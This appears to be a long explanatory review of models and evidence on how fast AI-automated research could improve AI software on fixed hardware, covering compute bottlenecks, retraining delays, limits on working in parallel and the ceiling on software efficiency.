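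Kokotajlo trusts the model less for takeoff than for the date of automated coding. He thinks disputes about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence on individual parameters, and he wants to re-examine whether experiments that must run one after another would limit takeoff speed. Lifland told AXRP that, at least in public, researchers have hardly studied how quickly AI's taste improves with general capability. He suggested testing how well successive AI systems predict experimental results or come up with research ideas, which would replace the borrowed estimate of m with a direct one.

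## Whether computing power for experiments limits the speed-up

AI researchers usually test an idea by training models with it, which takes compute. In a software explosion, the AI workforce could grow a thousandfold or more while the number of chips stayed the same, so the workers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. They could design better experiments and stop failing ones early, but they would eventually run out of such improvements. Progress would then slow, because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last.

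Both sides of the debate accept that experiments need compute, but they disagree about how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma).

### Three cases

The AI Futures Model combines compute and coding labour with a formula that economists call a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. Applied to AI research as a whole, it gives research effort as

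F = (α × L^ρ + (1 − α) × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here L is cognitive labour, C is compute for experiments and α is the weight of labour. F replaces R in Jones's equation, so the growth rate of software is proportional to F^λ × S^(−β). Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI can do all the research, so that labour grows with software while compute stays fixed. They then worked out when growth becomes explosive.

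| σ | Effect of unlimited labour | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Research effort reaches a ceiling | β < 0 |
| Exactly 1 | Research effort rises without limit, but more slowly than labour | λα > β |
| Above 1 | Research effort eventually rises in proportion to labour | λ > β |

If σ is 1, the formula reduces to L^α × C^(1−α), the version in Forethought's model. If σ is above 1, labour can produce research effort without compute, so α drops out of the condition. If σ is below 1, effort stops growing, and the growth rate can keep rising only if each discovery makes the next one easier (β < 0). In that case, a fixed team of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

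These conditions describe the long run. Even with σ below 1, software could improve very quickly for a year, so whether it reaches the 5-OOM threshold depends on how high the ceiling is.

### How high the ceiling is

Suppose we measure labour and compute so that both equal 1 today and give them equal weight. Research effort is then also 1, and as labour grows without limit it approaches

2^(σ/(1−σ))

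Raising this ceiling to the power λ gives the fastest possible pace of progress, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

| σ | Ceiling on research effort, and on pace if λ is 1 | Ceiling on pace if λ is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | 512 | 42 |
| 0.95 | 520,000 | 2,700 |

The last column uses Forethought's median for λ, which applies only to the number of researchers, so the column's figures are too pessimistic for a workforce that mostly thinks faster.

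If training efficiency now doubles every six months, improving it by five orders of magnitude in a year requires an average speed-up of 8.3. This is impossible if σ is 0.7 or less, however many AI researchers the company has. If σ is 0.8, it is possible only if λ is close to 1.

The requirement is much higher once ideas get harder to find. Suppose a company reached its ceiling on the first day and stayed there, with M as the speed-up that this effort would produce at today's level of difficulty. The number of years it would need for five orders of magnitude is

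(100,000^β − 1) / (1.39 × β × M)

where 1.39 is the present growth rate, in log points a year. With Forethought's difficulty exponent, 0.50 in units of training efficiency, M would have to be about 455 to finish within a year. With the AI Futures Model's 0.315, it would have to be about 84. Depending on λ and on which exponent is right, σ would have to be at least 0.87 to 0.94.

Even that is generous, because no company could start at the ceiling. With a σ of 0.9, labour would have to grow to about seven billion times today's level to reach half the ceiling of 512, and Forethought's 900-fold increase in labour would raise research effort only 16-fold. The ceiling is also lower if compute has a greater weight. With a weight of two thirds, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, it falls from 512 to 38 at a σ of 0.9, and from 16 to 5 at a σ of 0.8.

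Acceleration would stop long before effort reached the ceiling. When σ is below 1, extra labour becomes less useful as labour grows more abundant, so α falls. If labour and computing power start with equal weights, a 900-fold increase in labour lowers α from 0.5 to 0.32 if σ is 0.9, and to 0.05 if σ is 0.7. With Forethought's medians for λ and β, r would fall from 1.2 to about 0.8 or 0.1, respectively. In both cases, research would be faster than before automation, but it would start to slow down immediately after the initial jump.

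### The case for a low sigma

Erdil and Barnett made the best-known version of the objection in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They thought a software explosion would have about an even chance if research needed only researchers, but that this assumption was probably wrong. They had no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they looked at other industries. A study of US manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. Erdil and Barnett used this value to argue that the loop would fizzle out after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

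They did not show the calculation, but one based on the falling weight of labour gives a similar result. With a σ of 0.7, equal starting weights and Forethought's other medians, r drops below 1 once labour has grown 2.2-fold.

Erdil and Barnett also pointed out that, of the software fields they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though they accepted that it doesn't show whether labour could replace them. They also noted that software libraries and AI coding tools have already automated much of the programming in research without causing an explosion of progress. This is evidence about how well one research task can replace another, and only indirect evidence about whether labour can replace compute. They called all this evidence low in quality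 and didn't rule out a σ of 1 or more, but they thought a software explosion should be treated as unlikely by default.

### Why AI research might differ from manufacturing

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) responds to the argument that computing power would limit the speed-up. Economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87. If these applied to AI research, they would limit the pace of AI progress to between 2 and 100 times today's. Davidson gives several reasons to doubt that they do. The estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, whereas a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster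 ones.

Estimates of σ over longer periods tend to be higher, and a value of 1 describes long-run economic growth well. Davidson cited a hypothesis from Charles Jones that firms can't use a sudden influx of labour well at first, but eventually invent production methods that suit it. Fast-thinking AI might reorganise research in days or weeks. But long-run growth is weak evidence about what happens when capital is fixed, because economies have accumulated capital as they grew.

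Davidson estimated σ by working backwards from the maximum speed-up he found plausible. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, he considered a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which led him to a σ between 0.83 and 1. He acknowledged that a sceptic could accept a low maximum. The interviews with AI researchers don't rule out a low maximum, since Forethought's adjusted average from them was a tenfold speed-up, and a σ of 0.83 gives a speed-up between 4 and 10 for the same workforce, depending on λ.

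Three other replies concern how AI research works:

- Researchers could learn from smaller experiments and extrapolate the results to larger models.
- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.
- Some improvements, such as better scaffolding, need few large experiments, and only one route has to work.

Eth and Davidson also rely on the second reply, noting that algorithmic progress has made experiments more efficient in the past. Such efficiency gains could remove the ceiling. Suppose that doubling software halves the compute needed both to run an AI researcher and to run an experiment. The company can then run twice as many of each, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. Progress accelerates if λ is above β, a condition easier to satisfy than Forethought's own. This argument holds only if experiments on models of a fixed capability remain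 informative as the best models improve.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ from AI companies themselves. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. If companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute, their response to prices reveals σ:

ln(C/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

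Here C is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and p is the price of compute. When the price of compute halves relative to wages, compute per employee should rise by a factor of 2^σ.

Compute became much cheaper over the period, and companies increased compute per employee by proportionally more than prices fell. The estimated σ was 2.58, which means that halving the relative price of compute raises compute per employee about sixfold. With this value there is no ceiling, and Erdil and Barnett's objection fails.

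Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute as the second input with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning the number of full-size training runs a company could do with its research compute. Frontier training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper, so the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if staff couldn't replace large experiments. This version estimates σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

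Random error in the data can't easily explain the gap. The standard errors are 0.66 for the first estimate and 0.42 for the second, so the first stays above 1 and the second below 1 even if each moves two standard errors towards the other. The difference comes from the choice of input. If raw compute were the right input, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, but it moved the estimate from above 1 to below 1. That counts against the first version, though both could be wrong.

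The biggest weakness is that Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute. They took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, even though they wanted to measure the effect of that number. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the second version accounts for 98% of the variation. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

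The other data are also rough. Headcounts include staff who do no research, many wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the mix of chips at each company is partly guesswork. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as similar across several checks, but in one of them, which calculates compute prices differently, the first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, about one standard error below 1. A value of 0.89 would again put a ceiling on research effort, at roughly 300 times today's level if labour and compute have equal weight.

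### Whether experiments must keep up with the frontier

In the near-frontier version, better algorithms do not let a company run more of the experiments it needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many experiments at the old level of capability. But it can also train a more capable frontier model with the same chips, and an experiment near the new frontier takes as much computing power as one near the old frontier did. The number of near-frontier experiments it can run therefore stays the same, as Chan and colleagues also point out. A company could avoid this for a while by not training more capable models and using the computing power it saves for more experiments.

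Extrapolation from small experiments helps only if it keeps improving. If a run at a thousandth of the frontier size is as informative as a full one, the company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments, but that number doesn't keep growing. To increase it further, AI researchers would have to learn as much from even smaller fractions of a frontier run. Smarter researchers could also get around the limit by making each experiment more informative, as research taste does in the AI Futures Model.

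Changing the input doesn't rule out methods that need few experiments, since frontier runs never limited them. But scaffolding doesn't improve training efficiency, so it would count towards the 5-OOM threshold only if it produced better AI researchers who then found more efficient ways to train.

Forethought also argues from history that near-frontier experiments have not been the bottleneck. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of these experiments the world can run has fallen considerably over ten years. If they were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it has not. This is probably the best evidence against a σ near zero for frontier experiments. It is weaker if much of the measured progress came from older inventions becoming more valuable as compute grew, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer.

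In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch, Josephson (2025) argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to find and test. His team at the University of Chicago classified advances in language models by whether they help at small scale, using published work and tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three that help at small scale, layer normalisation, rotary position embeddings and FlashAttention, together cut the compute needed for training about 3.5-fold. The team credits the transformer with a 10- to 50-fold saving at large scale. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, seemed of little use in tests on small models in 2019 but became important as models grew.

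Josephson suggests that scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of all past gains. That share looks too high if we count doublings, as models of the feedback loop do. The three small-scale advances together gave a 3.5-fold gain, or 1.8 doublings, compared with 3.3 to 5.6 doublings for the transformer. But a gain of five orders of magnitude from small-scale advances alone would still take more than nine further sets as valuable as those three. Josephson acknowledges that nearly all the scale-dependent advances his team found were the transformer and its derivatives, and that the team didn't test each algorithm at several scales or study post-training.

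Replying to Davidson, Josephson says that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, and that experiments of this size are probably enough to identify promising ideas without constant frontier runs. This supports his claim that companies with more compute have an advantage. But it also weakens the case for a bottleneck, because a software explosion would begin at a company that already has a very large stock of chips. With fixed hardware, the company could still run many medium-sized experiments, though it couldn't test ideas at larger scales than before.

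The disagreement can be reduced to a number. Suppose that when the effective compute of frontier runs grows by some factor, a useful experiment has to grow by that factor to the power η (eta). If η is 1, experiments must grow in proportion to the frontier, and their number stays constant on fixed hardware. If η is 0.5, a 100-fold gain in training efficiency makes the necessary experiments only 10 times larger in effective compute, so the same chips can run 10 times as many. If labour can't replace experiments at all, progress accelerates when

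λ × (1 − η) > β

If λ is 0.6 and the difficulty exponent is Forethought's 0.50, η would have to be below about 0.17, so useful experiments could hardly grow. With the AI Futures Model's exponent of 0.315, η could be as high as 0.47.

Nobody has measured η at frontier scale. Chan and colleagues (September 2026) call the evidence mixed. They say that low-compute experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales, but that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs and could improve these methods with more research.

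### What a sigma of 1 assumes

Forethought's simulation sets σ to exactly 1, so labour keeps the same weight however abundant it becomes. With equal weights on labour and computing power, each doubling of labour raises research effort by 41%, whether the company has a thousand AI researchers or a trillion.

Forethought argues that any σ between 0.83 and 1 gives similar results until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. But the results already differ at the start of its simulation, where a 900-fold increase in labour raises research effort 30-fold if σ is 1 and 10-fold if σ is 0.83.

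At the 5-OOM threshold, software would have made training 100,000 times more efficient. In Forethought's units, that is worth ten orders of magnitude of extra labour, on top of the initial 900-fold increase. With a σ of 1, this would raise research effort about three-million-fold on the same chips. With a σ of 0.9, effort could never rise more than 512-fold, and with a σ of 0.83 the limit would be about 32-fold.

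Davidson thinks a σ of 1 is probably slightly too high. Taking compute bottlenecks into account, he tentatively estimated a 10 to 40% chance of gaining at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. He didn't calculate this range from a model. Raising σ from 0.8 to 1 would change the outcome from practically impossible to plausible, and the available data can't distinguish between the two values.

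## Training runs and other steps that take time

Even with unlimited AI researchers and plenty of compute, a company would have to wait for its models to train. Chan and colleagues report that training a frontier model can take three months or more. The AI researchers can keep working in the meantime, but most of their discoveries can't make them smarter until a new model is ready. Some experiments also have to run one after another, because each depends on the result of the last.

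Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, puts the gap between frontier models at one to two years. If AI reduced the time for all other work to zero and training still took three months, new models would appear four to eight times as often as now. Training efficiency now doubles every six months, so reaching the 5-OOM threshold would require an average speed-up of 8.3. Either each new model would therefore have to bring a bigger gain than models do today, or training would have to get shorter.

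### Trading efficiency for shorter training runs

When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought accounts for this tradeoff in a variant of its simulation by assuming that training runs must become half as long whenever the pace of software progress doubles.

Suppose that, ignoring training time, software has to double N times before the pace of progress doubles. When training time is included, one more doubling goes into halving the length of the training run, so the pace doubles only after N + 1 doublings.

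The doubling-time rule needs a matching change. Let x stand for β − λα, so that each doubling of software takes 2^x times as long as the one before. When progress accelerates, x is negative and equals −1/N. Replacing N with N + 1 turns it into −1/(N + 1), which is the same as

x / (1 + |x|)

When progress slows, x is positive and the pace halves after 1/x doublings. The company can then lengthen its training runs, which puts more compute into each model and delays the halving by one doubling. The formula is the same whether progress slows or accelerates. Forethought's appendix reverses the sign of x, but its final formula is correct except that λ should be λα.

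If N is 5, the exponent changes from −1/5 to −1/6. Each doubling then takes 89% as long as the one before it, instead of 87%, and reaching any given pace takes about 19% longer.

| N | Length of each doubling relative to the last, without retraining | With retraining | Extra time to reach a given pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 71% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 19% |
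| 20 | 0.966 | 0.968 | 5% |

Retraining makes the most difference when progress would otherwise accelerate very sharply. Forethought treats an N of about 5 as typical of the cases where progress accelerates at all, while its overall median parameters give an N of 20. In the 17-month example from Chan and colleagues, N is about 2.6, and the same adjustment would delay the tenfold pace to about 23 months.

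Accounting for retraining barely changes the simulation's results. With retraining, it gives a 57% chance of fitting three years of overall AI progress into one year and a 19% chance of fitting ten years into one, compared with 56% and 17% in the comparison run without retraining. The small increase may be noise, since Forethought's main results, also without retraining, are 57% and 18%. But the adjustment also makes slowdowns milder, and progress slows from the start in about two-fifths of the runs.

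The adjustment also doesn't change the initial speed-up. Three years of overall progress in one year means six years of software progress, and the median initial speed-up is already eight. Most runs that reach three years therefore need little further acceleration.

However, halving the training run uses up a whole doubling of training efficiency, which equals two doublings of software in Forethought's simulation, so N should arguably become N + 2. For N = 5, the delay would then be about 37% instead of 19%, which is still modest.

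### When training is still slow at the start

Forethought's research note also models a more abrupt change, in which AI takes over all the research while a training run still lasts 100 days. By then, training efficiency is doubling roughly once a month. The company keeps training the same model with improving methods, but the original 100 days account for most of its total effective training for a long time. After 60 days, each new unit of training computation is as effective as four of the original units, but that total has grown only 1.6-fold. The AI researchers improve in step with that total.

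The table gives the number of months until the equations reach infinity. The lower rows also assume faster progress at the start.

| N | No retraining | 30-day first run | 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | not given | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The explosion now takes 2 to 3.5 times as long with retraining as without it. All four cases finish within a year without retraining, but only the two most extreme do if the first training run takes 100 days.

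Forethought attributes the difference to assumptions about how suddenly automation arrives. The N + 1 rule assumes that companies have been shortening their training runs all along, so runs are already short when progress becomes very fast, while the spreadsheets assume that no company has prepared.

Forethought's main simulation begins with a sudden eightfold speed-up, but its retraining variant uses the gradual rule. For training to keep up with the jump, a three-month run would have to shrink to about 11 days. That would require three doublings of training efficiency, or 18 months of progress at the recent pace. Forethought says its estimate of the initial speed-up already allows for training time. The interviewees may have had training in mind when they estimated overall progress, but the growth model that gave a 15-fold speed-up has no term for training time.

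### Growth in rounds

Ord studies what happens when improvement comes in rounds, using what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. In a smooth equation of the form dS/dt = f(S), the time until software becomes infinite is the integral of 1/f(S) from today's level upwards. Ord replaces the smooth equation with two others:

S_(n+1) = S_n + f(S_n)

t_n = T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n

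S_n is the software level after n rounds, T_n is the generation time of round n, and t_n is the date when that round ends. Ord proves that the software level becomes infinite by a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit.

If successive rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, so software never becomes infinite, however large the gains. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example, their total length is finite, and even a fixed gain per round makes software infinite in that time. With rounds of constant length, a rule that gives hyperbolic growth in the smooth version, such as f(S) = S², gives only double-exponential growth, which is extremely fast but stays finite.

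A model that tracks only doubling times can miss this. A one-second round that doubles software has the same doubling time as a two-second round that quadruples it. Doubling times can also shrink towards zero while rounds stay the same length, if the gain per round keeps growing. Forethought's retraining variant avoids the problem by assuming that training runs can get shorter indefinitely.

Ord thinks the time needed to produce each new generation of AI can't keep shrinking indefinitely. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, designing a better way to pretrain models takes months, and redesigning a model's scaffolding can take seconds. But the quickest improvement loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out unless the rest improves too. Once generation times reach a minimum, a constant percentage gain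 per generation produces exponential growth. Progress would speed up as machines replaced people, settle at a much faster but steady growth rate, and level off as software neared its limits.

Ord argues from plausibility, because he has no measurement of the minimum. His argument also matters more for whether progress could become infinite than for whether it could reach the 5-OOM threshold, which a company could cross in a limited number of rounds.

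| New AI researchers arrive | Gain per round needed for five OOMs in a year | Months to five OOMs in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Every three months | 18-fold | 15 |
| Every month | 2.6-fold | 10 |
| Every week | 1.25-fold | 8 |
| Continuously | | 7 |

The example starts with an eightfold speed-up and a training efficiency that had been doubling every six months. It uses Forethought's median exponents and assumes no ceiling on software. The old AI researchers keep working until the new ones arrive, and the new ones benefit from everything found up to that day. Even with these generous assumptions, three-month rounds double the time to the threshold, to more than a year, while weekly rounds add only about a month.

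Ord warns that progress doesn't have to become infinite to be a concern. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, society would still face a decade of progress every year.

### Limits on working in parallel

More AI researchers can shorten a round only if they can divide up the work. Jones's equation has no limit on this. With λ at 0.6, it implies that about 23 million times today's research effort, compute included, would double training efficiency in ten minutes. In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, Trammell turns his objection to such extrapolations into an extra input, "parallelization technology", which includes tools such as the software with which Anthropic runs teams of AI agents. This technology limits how much effort counts, so R in Jones's equation becomes

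min(R, P)

where P is the most effort that can usefully work at once.

The effect depends on how fast P grows. Suppose AI labour grows in proportion to software, as in Forethought's model, but the amount the company can use grows only as S^θ, with θ (theta) below 1. Once that limit binds, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λαθ−β), so progress accelerates only if θ is above 1/r. θ would have to exceed 0.83 with Forethought's median r of 1.2, or 0.72 with the r of 1.39 in Chan and colleagues' example.

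In Trammell's model, a historical estimate of r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an estimate above 1 is no longer enough to show that one would happen. He thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up in the past, when the number of researchers grew slowly. That is weak evidence about whether it would keep up with a workforce that grows a thousandfold in a year.

He gives two reasons why AI research can't run entirely in parallel. A training run includes calculations that must wait for earlier ones. Extra chips therefore allow more runs at once, but only technological advances such as faster chips make each run shorter. In a software explosion the chips stay the same, so better algorithms are the main way to shorten a run. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives examples of inherently sequential problems, including simulating some physical systems, but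 it concerns computation and doesn't measure how much of AI research is inherently sequential.

The other reason is that a million researchers each need something useful to do, and have to learn from each other's results. Trammell suggests that the biases shared by copies of one model could slow research, just as a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to make AI teams more diverse eventually. AI researchers could also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without adding more researchers to coordinate.

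Researchers could measure some of this now. Trammell proposes giving the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, to larger and larger groups of AI agents for a fixed time, and finding the point at which extra agents stop helping. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that point moves. The experiment has to separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem.

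### Improving a model without retraining it

Chan and colleagues say companies can get around long training runs by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given capability with less training. They say there is no direct evidence on how much time-consuming steps would slow progress, and that it is unclear how far either workaround can go.

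Post-training has the better record of large, quick gains. Eth and Davidson noted that single techniques have often improved performance in particular domains as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Better prompts, new tools and more efficient ways of running a model can take effect almost at once, so Forethought models them with the no-retraining version of its spreadsheet. If such gains continued, the short durations in the no-retraining column would apply.

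The gains from such techniques probably would not continue for long on one model. Even if each technique were equivalent to five times the training compute in every domain and none overlapped, it would take more than seven of them to match 100,000 times the training compute. Forethought and Ord both suspect that the gains would run out if the underlying model stayed the same, but neither has data on how quickly.

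The N + 1 rule relies on more efficient training to shorten training runs. But halving the number of calculations halves the training time only if the company can still spread the remaining work across all its chips, a condition the rule leaves out. Forethought acknowledges that if the company can't do this, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

AI companies have much of the missing evidence, because they know how long their training runs last and how much their models improve from one run to the next. Ord suggests requiring them to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Chan and colleagues also want companies to report how much training runs and experiments delay progress.

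## How far software can improve on fixed hardware

Slow training runs can delay the feedback loop, but even without delays it would eventually end, because software has "effective limits" beyond which it cannot improve on given hardware. A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best. Forethought gives the example of a basic calculator, which no software could make as capable as a top human expert.

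The growth equation contains no such limits and can reach infinity, so anyone who uses it to estimate the size of an explosion has to add a ceiling. With a ceiling, progress speeds up for a while, then slows down and stops. Davidson and colleagues point out that a higher ceiling also raises the top speed, because progress has longer to accelerate.

Forethought estimates that when a company first fully automates its research, its software will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from the limits. This range is the sum of the gap between the first automated researchers' learning and human learning, and the gap between human learning and the best learning possible.

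### From automated researchers to human learning

The human brain does the equivalent of very roughly 10^15 operations a second. A person who takes thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds, to become an expert therefore uses about 10^24 operations. Forethought assumes that a company would train ASARA, an AI that fully automates AI research, with 10^28 operations, a tenth of what Epoch thought the largest AI company could manage by 2030. If the trained AI did as much useful work per operation as a human expert, its training would have been 10,000 times (4 OOMs) less efficient than human learning.

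The assumption about useful work follows from how Forethought defines ASARA. A company that trains its AI at 10^21 operations a second could later use the same compute to run a million AI workers at 10^15 operations a second each. For a company with 1,000 researchers, that is about the same as 30 copies of each researcher working 30 times as fast.

Forethought widens the estimated gap to between 2 and 6 OOMs because neither the brain's computation nor ASARA's training compute is well known. Its earlier research note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), assumed 10^29 training operations and estimated a gap of 5 OOMs. The room for improvement therefore depends on how companies reach full automation. If they reach it with less compute and better algorithms, they will already have made some of the possible improvements.

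This is the better-supported part of the estimate, because human brains show that such efficient learning is possible. But at the central estimate of 4 OOMs, matching human learning would still leave software a factor of ten short of the 5-OOM threshold.

### Beyond human learning

For the second gap, Forethought asked various people how AI could learn more efficiently than humans and had them guess the size of each gain.

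| Source of improvement | Gain in learning efficiency |
|---|---|
| More data | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Variation between people, fewer physical constraints and better coordination | about 30 to 10,000 times in total |

The largest item comes from applying the Chinchilla study to the brain. The study recommends training a language model on about 20 tokens per parameter. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, which play a role similar to parameters, but if it takes in one data point a second, it receives only about 10^9 in thirty years, or one for every 100,000 synapses. By Chinchilla's formula, a smaller model trained on more data could match the brain's performance with 4.5 orders of magnitude less training compute.

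The formula can't apply literally to the brain. Cutting 10^24 operations by 4.5 orders of magnitude leaves enough to train a model with about half a billion parameters. That is a third the size of the largest GPT-2, and models of that size don't come close to human ability. The brain must either learn much more from each data point than these models do or take in much more than one data point a second. Forethought accepts that the brain may follow a different rule, but still thinks more data would help, because no animal lives long enough to learn for thousands of years.

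The factor for relevant data starts at 3 because people spend at most eight hours a day on focused learning, while AI could learn around the clock. It goes up to 10 because people who become AI researchers also spend time learning subjects such as poetry and history. The factor for better data reflects how rarely people learn from material prepared by an outstanding communicator.

The other items concern the brain itself. Evolution found the brain's learning algorithm by blind search, so better ones probably exist. Brains also face biological constraints that computers don't, and people have to coordinate through language. To convert differences in ability into computation, Forethought roughly estimated that doubling the computation in a person's lifetime learning would add 30 IQ points, so a 100-point lead would be equivalent to a tenfold increase in computation.

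Multiplying all the low figures gives 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying all the high ones gives 14. Forethought lowered the upper figure to 10 but gave no calculation for the size of the cut. It made the cut partly because 14 seemed extremely high and partly because it was concerned about counting some gains twice. For example, the gains from more relevant data and from better data could easily overlap.

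The two gaps add up to 6 to 16 OOMs, or 6 to 16 years of overall AI progress at the recent rate of about tenfold growth in effective compute per year. Davidson and colleagues take the earlier note's midpoint of about 12 OOMs as the room for improvement and equate it with four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By that measure, the 5-OOM threshold is a little under two jumps.

### How the ceiling slows progress

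Forethought's simulation lowers r steadily as software approaches the limits. If x is the share of the distance already covered, measured in doublings, then

r = r₀ × (1 − x)

where r₀ is the starting value. Progress begins to slow when r drops below 1, which happens at x = 1 − 1/r₀. With the median r₀ of 1.2, this is after one sixth of the distance. With an r₀ of 3.6, the top of Forethought's range, it is after 72%.

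The next table applies this rule with Forethought's other medians. The calculation assumes that automation makes software progress eight times as fast, that training efficiency was doubling every six months before automation, and that training runs cause no further delay.

| Distance to the limits | Progress starts to slow after | Peak pace compared with recent years | Time to five OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
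| 6 OOMs | 1.0 OOMs | 9 times | more than 7 years |
| 8 OOMs | 1.3 OOMs | 9.5 times | about 20 months |
| 11 OOMs | 1.8 OOMs | 10 times | 12 to 13 months |
| 16 OOMs | 2.7 OOMs | 11 times | 10 months |
| No limit | never | no peak | 7 months |

Even if the limits are 16 orders of magnitude away, the feedback loop raises the pace only from 8 to 11 times the recent rate, so most of the speed-up comes from the initial jump to 8 times.

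The table counts each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software, as Forethought does. But in a footnote, Forethought converts years of AI progress into doublings at four a year, which puts the limits 24 to 64 doublings away. If these were doublings of software, the nearest limit would be only 3.6 OOMs of training efficiency away, and some runs could not reach the threshold. The published results can't be based on that reading, because some runs gain ten years of overall progress, which takes 80 doublings of software, more than the maximum of 64.

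Forethought also uses inconsistent distances to the limits of software. Its adjustment of r for worsening returns puts the limits 10 OOMs from today's software, which leaves 7 at full automation, but its simulation starts with an average of 11 OOMs left. If 11 is right, today's software is 14 OOMs from the limits, and r should start at about 1.3. If 7 is right, gaining five OOMs would take about two and a half years with the other medians unchanged.

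The steady decline in r is an assumption, and Forethought says it could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might stay close to their present level until software is within one OOM of the limits. In that case, even if the limits were only 6 OOMs away, the first five OOMs would take about seven months, the same as with no limits. Or returns might collapse far from the limits, for instance because many of the remaining improvements require enormous experiments. If the distance to the limits is at the low end of the range, how r declines matters more than whether the limits are a few OOMs further away.

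### Objections to the range

Forethought notes that nobody has observed gains this large in training efficiency, which is a reason to think the range is too high. Epoch found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell about 100-fold in three years, but it found no example of a much larger gain over any period.

Lukas Finnveden replied in a comment that Epoch's evidence measures how far compute can fall at fixed capability, whereas Forethought's 6 to 16 OOMs measure how far capability can rise at fixed compute, expressed as the extra compute the old methods would have needed. The first kind of gain reaches its limits much sooner; Forethought notes that nobody could train human-level AI with only the compute GPT-4 uses to produce a single token. The second kind matters more for a software explosion, because a company with a fixed stock of chips would use better methods to train more capable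 models.

Davidson agreed that this weakened the historical objection. He knew of no data on the second kind of gain but suggested how to get some. Researchers could use GPT-3's compute to train the best model they can today, then estimate how much compute methods from GPT-3's time would have needed to match it. The result could differ a lot from Epoch's figure, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with scale.

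Finnveden also thought that 14 OOMs beyond human learning was not absurdly high, since the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced. He estimated that conventional chips could become about 6 OOMs more energy-efficient than the brain before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy to erase a bit of information. Landauer's limit applies to hardware, however, and physics provides no comparable figure for how efficiently software can learn.

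Another reader made this point when Forethought published the paper on LessWrong, asking why better learning algorithms should be worth a factor of 3 to 30 and not 300 or 3 million. The reader worried that a formal simulation would make such guesses look like evidence. Davidson conceded that this item was especially poorly grounded. A reviewer had pointed out that further fundamental improvements might be possible, and he added the item because leaving it out would have biased the estimate downwards.

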